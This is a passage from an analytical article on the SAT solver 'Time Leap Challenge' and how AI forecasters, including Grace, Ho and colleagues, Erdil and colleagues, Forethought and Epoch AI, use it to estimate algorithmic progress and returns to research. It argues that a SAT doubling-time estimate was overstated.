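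Kotthoff also estimated each solver's contribution with a version of the Shapley value that accounts for time. From this limited analysis, the AI Index concludes that new techniques and more efficient implementations contributed equally. Kissat, the 2020 winner, owed its lead almost entirely to more efficient data structures and algorithms. Its developers wrote it for modern processors, so a test on modern hardware can't show how much of that lead would remain on a Pentium III.

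## How the result is used in AI forecasting

AI forecasters want to separate software progress from hardware progress because one could continue without the other. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a future in which AI systems do all AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, who would find further improvements. But each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

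A toy model from Forethought shows how these two effects work against each other. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the second and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in one and a half months, so progress speeds up.

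Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. To estimate r from past data, forecasters need a rate of progress for software alone.

Forecasters also ask the reverse question of how much faster hardware would improve old methods. Team HW tests this directly for SAT. The new computer more than doubled the average score of the old clause-learning solvers but did not improve the score of Knuth's plain DPLL solver, so the answer depends heavily on the method. The same question comes up for chess programs, and a commenter in an online discussion of chess engines and bigger computers pointed to the Time Leap Challenge as related work.

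### Grace's survey of six domains

Forecasters were interested in the split between algorithmic and hardware progress before the Time Leap Challenge. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) collected evidence on SAT, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, to learn how fast AI might improve once AI systems work on their own algorithms. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an "intelligence explosion" might take about that long.

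Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. In chess, Go and physics simulation, the evidence was consistent with an even split, though the estimates for chess were very noisy.

The SAT data come from the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Grace took 189 industrial and handcrafted formulas that appeared in two consecutive competitions and compared the fastest solving times. On average, the later time was 65% of the earlier one, a reduction of 19% a year, or a halving about every 3.2 years. For random formulas, the reduction was 12% a year at the 25th percentile of solving times and 29% at the 75th. The summary of Grace's report gives SAT progress as 5–15% a year, which does not match these figures.

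The competitions ran on the same hardware in 2007 and 2009, and on a newer processor with a lower clock speed in 2011, so these numbers mostly reflect software. They don't measure how much the old solvers would have gained from faster hardware. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, SAT algorithms improved about 60% as fast, which is within Grace's range. But the 60% figure relies on an assumed rate of hardware progress, whereas Fichte and colleagues tested old solvers on a new machine.

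Grace's average probably understates progress. It leaves out formulas that no solver could finish in the earlier year, and Grace explains that it gives too much weight to formulas that an early solver happened to finish quickly. Progress was also faster on harder formulas. Solving times fell by 24% a year for formulas that initially took more than 100 seconds, but by only 9% for those that took less than one second.

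The report also reproduces solving times from João Marques-Silva, in which the time for one formula fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. But Marques-Silva picked these formulas to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware the solvers ran on. Grace recommends giving more weight to competitions than to retrospective comparisons like this one. The Time Leap Challenge is also retrospective, though its benchmark formulas were chosen by difficulty, not to show progress.

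### The comparison with Moore's law

The main documented use of the experiment in AI forecasting is in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The study fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

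"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" mentions the SAT experiment only in its survey of earlier work and doesn't use it to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The paper cites the 2020 version of the experiment, reports that the two teams solved a similar number of instances, and takes this to suggest that algorithms were "just as impactful" as hardware. That wording fits the revised version, where the teams nearly tied, better than the 2020 version, where Team SW, which ran new solvers on old hardware, had a modest lead.

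In the same survey, Ho and colleagues describe algorithmic advances in several fields, including SAT solving, as "on par with hardware improvements following Moore's law", and add that such advances often amount to doubling the available computation every one to two years. For SAT, the experiment doesn't support this. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, and a doubling every two years gives a factor of about 1,000 over two decades. A SAT solver running on one core gains far less. The experiment doesn't provide a doubling time, but if algorithms tied with hardware, and hardware improved by the factor of 20 cited earlier from Koch and colleagues, then algorithms halved the necessary computation about every 4.6 years.

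The experiment also provides little evidence about AI hardware. Developers train large models on many chips at once, so what matters to them is how much total computation they can buy. The Time Leap Challenge measured neither the price of computation nor the gain from using more processors.

Ho and colleagues concluded that the growth in computation had contributed more to the performance of language models than algorithms had.

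### How one sentence became a doubling time

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, rely on the experiment more directly. They estimate r for several kinds of software, using a model from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of the software, I is the amount of research, and θ is a constant. A larger β means improvements get harder to find at a faster rate as A rises, and a larger λ means extra researchers speed up progress more. The returns to research are r = λ/β. If A and I both grow at steady exponential rates, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I, which makes it simple to estimate.

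For SAT, Erdil and colleagues use a doubling time of two years over the period 1997 to 2018. They derive this from the 2020 abstract's statement that algorithms had "at least as much impact" as hardware, combined with the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. For research input, they count SAT paper authors in OpenAlex, a database of scientific publications. The table shows their results for SAT and three other fields. The simple estimate divides the two growth rates, while the median and interval come from a Bayesian analysis.

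| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Simple estimate of r | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT has by far the highest r, although its efficiency grew more slowly than that of the two AI fields. This is because the number of SAT authors also grew slowly, by about 8% a year if one works backwards from the simple estimate. SAT is also the only field in the table whose whole interval lies above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress.

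Both of these distinctions depend on the two-year doubling time. That rate implies that algorithms became about 1,400 times more efficient over 21 years, whereas a tie on the machines in the experiment suggests a factor of around 20. For linear programming, Erdil and colleagues used the ninefold algorithmic speedup that Koch and colleagues measured, rather than Moore's law, which is why that doubling time is so much longer.

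With a doubling time of 4.6 years and the same growth in authors, the simple estimate for SAT falls from 4.17 to about 1.8, which is close to the estimates for the other three fields. Their intervals all extend well below 1, so the interval for SAT probably would too. The words "at least" in the abstract allow for faster algorithmic progress, but they don't justify a particular higher number.

Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the SAT estimate is weak because some SAT instances have seen much faster progress than others, the results depend on how one measures research input, and a single data point can't show whether the model is right. Their study of the chess engine Stockfish, which uses 255 measurements of its efficiency, gives an idea of the possible error. There the simple estimate of r was 2.4, but with the full statistical fit it fell below the threshold, to 0.83.

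The SAT estimate has since entered the debate about an intelligence explosion. Forethought lists an r of 3.5 for SAT solving, alongside estimates for chess, reinforcement learning and linear programming, but considers all four less relevant to the most advanced AI than the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. Its best guess for AI software is an r of roughly 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed.

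In Forethought's model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before, which is 61% as long if r is 3.5 and 73% if r is 1.8. Progress accelerates in both cases, so correcting the SAT figure would not overturn Forethought's argument, but it would remove the highest of the field-specific estimates.

### How far SAT resembles AI

The best reason to use the experiment is that it measured large gains from software outside machine learning. Most estimates for AI instead come from statistical models of systems that different companies built with different data and methods. Forethought also argues that evidence from algorithms in general would be useful if AI shifted to a very different approach, because the record of current methods might be a poor guide.

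However, SAT is only one example, and researchers studying algorithmic progress may notice it because it improved so much, a kind of selection that Grace warns about. Ho and colleagues summarize a broader study in which Sherry and Thompson examined more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems of moderate size, 30–43% of the families improved faster than hardware, while many others stagnated.

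Team SW is also an imperfect model of a world in which hardware stands still, because its solvers ran on a 1999 computer but their developers wrote and tested them on much newer ones. The experiment shows that modern algorithms work on old hardware, but not that researchers could have discovered them with it. Forethought raises the same concern about AI, where researchers need computation for experiments and might find far fewer improvements if the supply stopped growing. It responds that more efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, and that researchers can often predict the behavior of large systems from small ones. The SAT experiment can't settle how much algorithmic progress depends on better hardware, since nobody restricted the developers' computers.

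Another difference is that a SAT solver searches for an exact answer to a given formula, while training produces a model whose quality depends on its data. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, suggests in a 2026 review that better data may account for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models. The SAT experiment has no equivalent, because both teams received the same 200 formulas.

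Gains in AI can also depend on the scale of the computation. The review describes *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at a budget of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of this gain comes from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000 figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

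If this is right, part of the measured software progress in AI comes from using more computation on a few good ideas. A time leap contest between an LSTM and a Transformer would give very different results depending on how much computation was allowed.

SAT algorithms can show the same effect. In the earlier example with running times of cⁿ, lowering c from 1.1 to 1.05 helped a solver limited to a trillion steps as much as a computer 280 billion times faster would have. For a solver limited to a million steps, the same improvement is equivalent to a computer about 530,000 times faster. The Time Leap Challenge found a near-tie using one time limit and one pair of machines, so forecasters can't assume that larger computations would give the same ratio.

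### Current estimates for AI

The 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues, a halving time of eight months, corresponds to a gain of about three times a year. Epoch AI's review calls this too conservative. It lists several estimates from 2025, with central values between 3 and 20 times a year and very wide uncertainty. The author's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 estimate, this includes post-training, the additional training that teaches a language model skills such as reasoning or following instructions.

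| Source | What it covers | Time to halve the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Grace | SAT competitions, 2007–2011 | 3.2 years |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT, assuming parity with Moore's law | 2 years |
| Tie in the Time Leap Challenge | SAT, assuming 20 times faster hardware | 4.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | AI training, best guess in 2026 | 3.6 months (2 to 12) |

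Even the fastest SAT rate in the table is three times slower than the 2024 estimate for language models, so forecasters who based their rate for AI on SAT would have set it far too low.

The review finds rapid progress likely but describes the evidence behind the AI estimates as "pretty shoddy". Companies often don't publish how much computation they used, and benchmarks become too easy before they can be used to measure a long trend. One of the author's own models was based on the assumption that all AI companies had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a coauthor of one of the other estimates, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

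Faster software progress would raise the estimates of r several-fold and make an intelligence explosion seem more likely. But if much of the progress came from larger training runs, r is lower than estimated, because gains attributed to researchers also depended on more hardware. The review's author thinks the net effect is uncertain but now considers a software-only explosion less likely.

One comparison in the review comes close to a time leap experiment for AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 from 2020 but scored substantially higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The review's estimate of a gain of 2 to 5 times a year is based on this and similar models. Like Team SW, gpt-oss-20b combines new methods with an old computing budget. The counterpart to Team HW would be a model trained with 2020 methods and a present-day computing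 budget. There is little evidence from released models of how well such a model would perform, so someone would have to train one.
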